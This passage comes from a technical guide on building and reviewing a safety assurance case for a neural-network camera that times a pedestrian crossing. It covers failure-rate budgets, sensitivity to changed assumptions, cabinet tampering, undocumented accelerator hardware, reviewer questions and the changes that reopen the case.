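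The thermal camera's maker publishes no failure data, so this estimate assumes one dangerous failure every ten years. With the monthly test, the camera would then be out of action 0.4% of the time. During that time, the ordinary camera would cut short 1% of slow crossings, which adds 0.004 percentage points to the overall share cut short.

The total is 0.075% + 0.003% + 0.004% = 0.082%, or about 11 slow crossings a year, below the limit of 13. Model errors account for more than nine-tenths of the total.

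The sum leaves out tampering because nobody can give a credible rate for it. The top claim therefore also depends on the tampering claim, including the assumption about the cabinet. The result also doesn't give the whole crossing SIL 2, because only the random hardware failures meet that hourly limit.

### Changing one assumption at a time

| Changed assumption | Model performance | Chance faults | Tampering | Response |
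|---|---|---|---|---|
| The memory has no error correction | Holds | Falls, 139 FIT | Holds | Holds |
| The stored images miss half the dangerous failures | Holds | Falls, 232 FIT | Holds | Holds |
| Both channels use the same model | Falls, about 1% cut short | Holds | Weaker | Holds |
| An attacker can open the cabinet | Holds only for genuine images | Holds | Falls | Holds, but the attack may not trigger it |

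If the memory has no error correction, the device's dangerous failures rise to 1,000 FIT and a total of 139 FIT escape detection, which exceeds the 100 FIT limit. The limit is useful even though the yearly number of shortened crossings barely changes, because a single undetected failure could cut short about 540 slow crossings at the same place in 15 days. A yearly average over many cameras would hide this, and a supplier might cite that average to argue that the limit is too strict.

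The assurance case also needs evidence for the error correction itself. *Safe-NEureka* (2026) describes a protected accelerator for satellites and a simulation of 100,000 faults in its circuits. Faults in the voting and error-correction logic caused the failures that still reached memory.

The reference check could miss half the faults if, after an update, someone relaxes the comparison from exact scores to "person found". The undetected failure rate would then rise to 232 FIT, and the device's safe failure fraction would fall from 95% to 75%, which limits a single device of this type to SIL 1.

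In the unprotected version of the satellite accelerator, the observable controller faults mostly caused wrong results rather than hangs. A timeout detects hangs, so it can't be relied on to catch the missing half.

If the authority replaces the thermal camera with a second ordinary camera running the same model, the share of slow crossings cut short returns to about 1%, because both channels make the same model errors. That is 131 slow crossings a year, ten times the limit. A supplier might multiply 1% by 1% and claim a rate of 1 in 10,000, but that calculation is valid only if the two channels' errors are independent.

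The second copy still helps against hardware faults, but one false update could now reach both cameras.

An attacker who opens the cabinet could disconnect the cameras and play recordings of an empty road into both inputs. The networks would correctly classify the recordings as "clear", the stored images would still produce the right scores, and the painted marks would appear in the right place. If the signal controller is in the same cabinet, the attacker might also shorten the 10-second minimum.

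A door switch could select the full 15 seconds until a technician resets it, but an attacker who knows about the switch might defeat it. Cameras that sign their images would protect against the recordings, but not against a magnetic pulse aimed at the chip. A better lock and a separate compartment for the controller are cheaper first steps. If the authority can't control who opens the cabinet, it should use the fixed 15 seconds.

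### When the maker publishes no failure data

Kučerák and colleagues note that makers of commercial inference accelerators generally don't publish how their products fail under transient disturbances. The team couldn't even find a documented way to read the firmware version of the Neural Compute Stick 2.

An engineer who uses such a part doesn't know how often it fails, what share of its failures are dangerous, or which blocks are protected. Two units with the same label might also contain different firmware. Good results on one unit don't resolve any of these unknowns.

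**Testing the part.** Beam, pulse and low-voltage tests can show how the part fails and how often neutrons affect it, but field experience is needed to learn about hidden defects and ageing. To support the 400 FIT figure in the crossing case, 1,000 cameras would have to run for about ten months without a dangerous failure. During that time, the crossings could use a fixed time of 15 seconds, and the authority could rerun saved images to look for wrong scores.

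Research projects sometimes do part of this work. According to CORDIS, the EU's service for research results, the SAFEXPLAIN project analysed NVIDIA's Orin platform and chose settings to serve as a basis for guaranteeing response times. This analysis would help support a claim about late results, but it doesn't provide a failure rate.

The crossing case limits the thermal camera's role to catching the ordinary camera's mistakes, so the top claim holds even if the thermal camera fails once in ten years (about 11,400 FIT). This depends on testing the thermal camera every month. If it failed in its first year and nobody tested it, the crossing could cut short 1% of slow crossings for years.

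It is better to buy a part whose supplier provides a safety manual giving failure rates, the coverage of built-in checks and the conditions of use. Such a part costs more, and the designer still has to meet the conditions. For example, if they include a restart every 24 hours, the manual doesn't cover a camera that runs for months without restarting.

For the crossing, limiting the role is the best choice because a safe fallback already exists. An undocumented part is much harder to justify in a robot that can reach a person within a second, so the robot's designer should buy documented hardware or keep a conventional safety device.

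### Questions for the reviewer

*E-LENS* (2025) describes software tools that help assessors check a case's structure and content. A tool can easily find a claim with no evidence attached. It takes an engineer to notice that the evidence comes from a different board. A reviewer can start with these questions:

- What would happen to people if the network were always wrong?
- Which figures did someone measure, and which are estimates or judgements?
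- Do the tested chip, board, compiled model and number format match the installed ones?
- Which kinds of fault did the tests leave out?
- How long could an undetected failure last, and how many people would it affect?
- What do the two channels share: a model, a view, a power supply or a supplier?
- Who can open the cabinet, and who can sign an update?
- Has anyone triggered every fallback on the finished installation?
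- Which objections did the team reject, and why?

The guidance document ISO/IEC TR 5469 lists vulnerability to random hardware failures among the subjects of physical testing, so a reviewer can reasonably expect the assurance case to have a section on this vulnerability, even if the supplier's main concern is accuracy.

The reviewer should also ask why the crossing needs the network. A fixed 15 seconds would avoid all 11 shortened crossings a year but would lose up to 150 seconds of green time an hour. The assurance case can show the camera's risk, but the road authority has to decide whether the smoother traffic justifies it.

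### Common defects

An assurance case can't prove fault tolerance by citing a model's accuracy on a healthy device. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 were almost equally accurate on the Neural Compute Stick 2, but pulses corrupted VGG-11's answers about twice as often as ResNet-18's.

The reverse mistake is to treat a chip's reliability as evidence that the network is reliable. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) criticises earlier work for applying hardware risk techniques to AI without separating random hardware failures from design faults in software.

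If a supplier simulates bit flips and offers the result as a field failure rate, the reviewer should ask how often flips occur in the field. A finding that 1% of injected flips changed the answer doesn't include that frequency. The reviewer should also check which kinds of fault the simulation covered. *AFarePart*, for example, excludes permanent defects, so a good result there can't support a claim about ageing.

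If an assurance case offers a chip certificate as a system certificate, the reviewer can ask which claim it supports. In the crossing case, a certified chip might supply the 400 FIT figure and part of the diagnostic coverage. The certificate would not cover snow, the cabinet lock or whether the controller ignores old results.

**Untested recovery.** A supplier may describe a fallback in detail without ever having triggered it on the complete system. Even timely detection doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In all 25 of SMIRK's simulated scenes with pedestrians, the system detected the pedestrian and started braking at the first possible moment, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of those, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres a second.

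At the crossing, the tester should measure the time from the fault until the controller commits to the full 15 seconds. The test should continue through the restart, because a device that recovers with the wrong model could end the next clearance too early.

### Changes that reopen the case

| Change | Claims to reopen | Work to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Model performance, chance faults and tampering | The shadow trial and fault tests, with new reference scores and a new signature |
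| New compiler | Model performance and chance faults | A comparison of all scores on stored images, and the fault tests, since the weights may be in different places in memory |
| New driver or firmware | Chance faults, tampering and response | Timing, reload, restart and altered-file tests |
| Board revision | Chance faults, tampering and response | A check of the memory type and debug ports, then the pulse, low-voltage and recovery tests |
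| New site | Model performance, chance faults and tampering | A shadow trial, a correction for altitude and a check of who can reach the cabinet |
| New attack finding | Tampering, and any claim whose checks the attack can bypass | The attack itself, on a spare unit |

A camera's surroundings can also change, even if nobody touches the camera. Suppose a care home opens beside the crossing and the share of slow crossings rises from 1 in 20 to 1 in 5. The system still cuts short 0.082% of slow crossings, but that is now about 43 a year instead of 11. The authority accepted the original limit partly because it meant only 13 people a year, so it has to decide again whether the limit is acceptable.

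Hawkins and colleagues require the operator to keep checking such assumptions while the system is in use. The host can count slow crossings and monitor the temperature, but it can't detect every change. A supplier might switch to a memory chip without error correction under the same product number. On a device like the Neural Compute Stick 2, the owner may not be able to read the firmware version. The purchase contract should therefore require the supplier to announce any hardware, firmware or compiler change before delivery, early enough for the assessor to repeat the affected tests.
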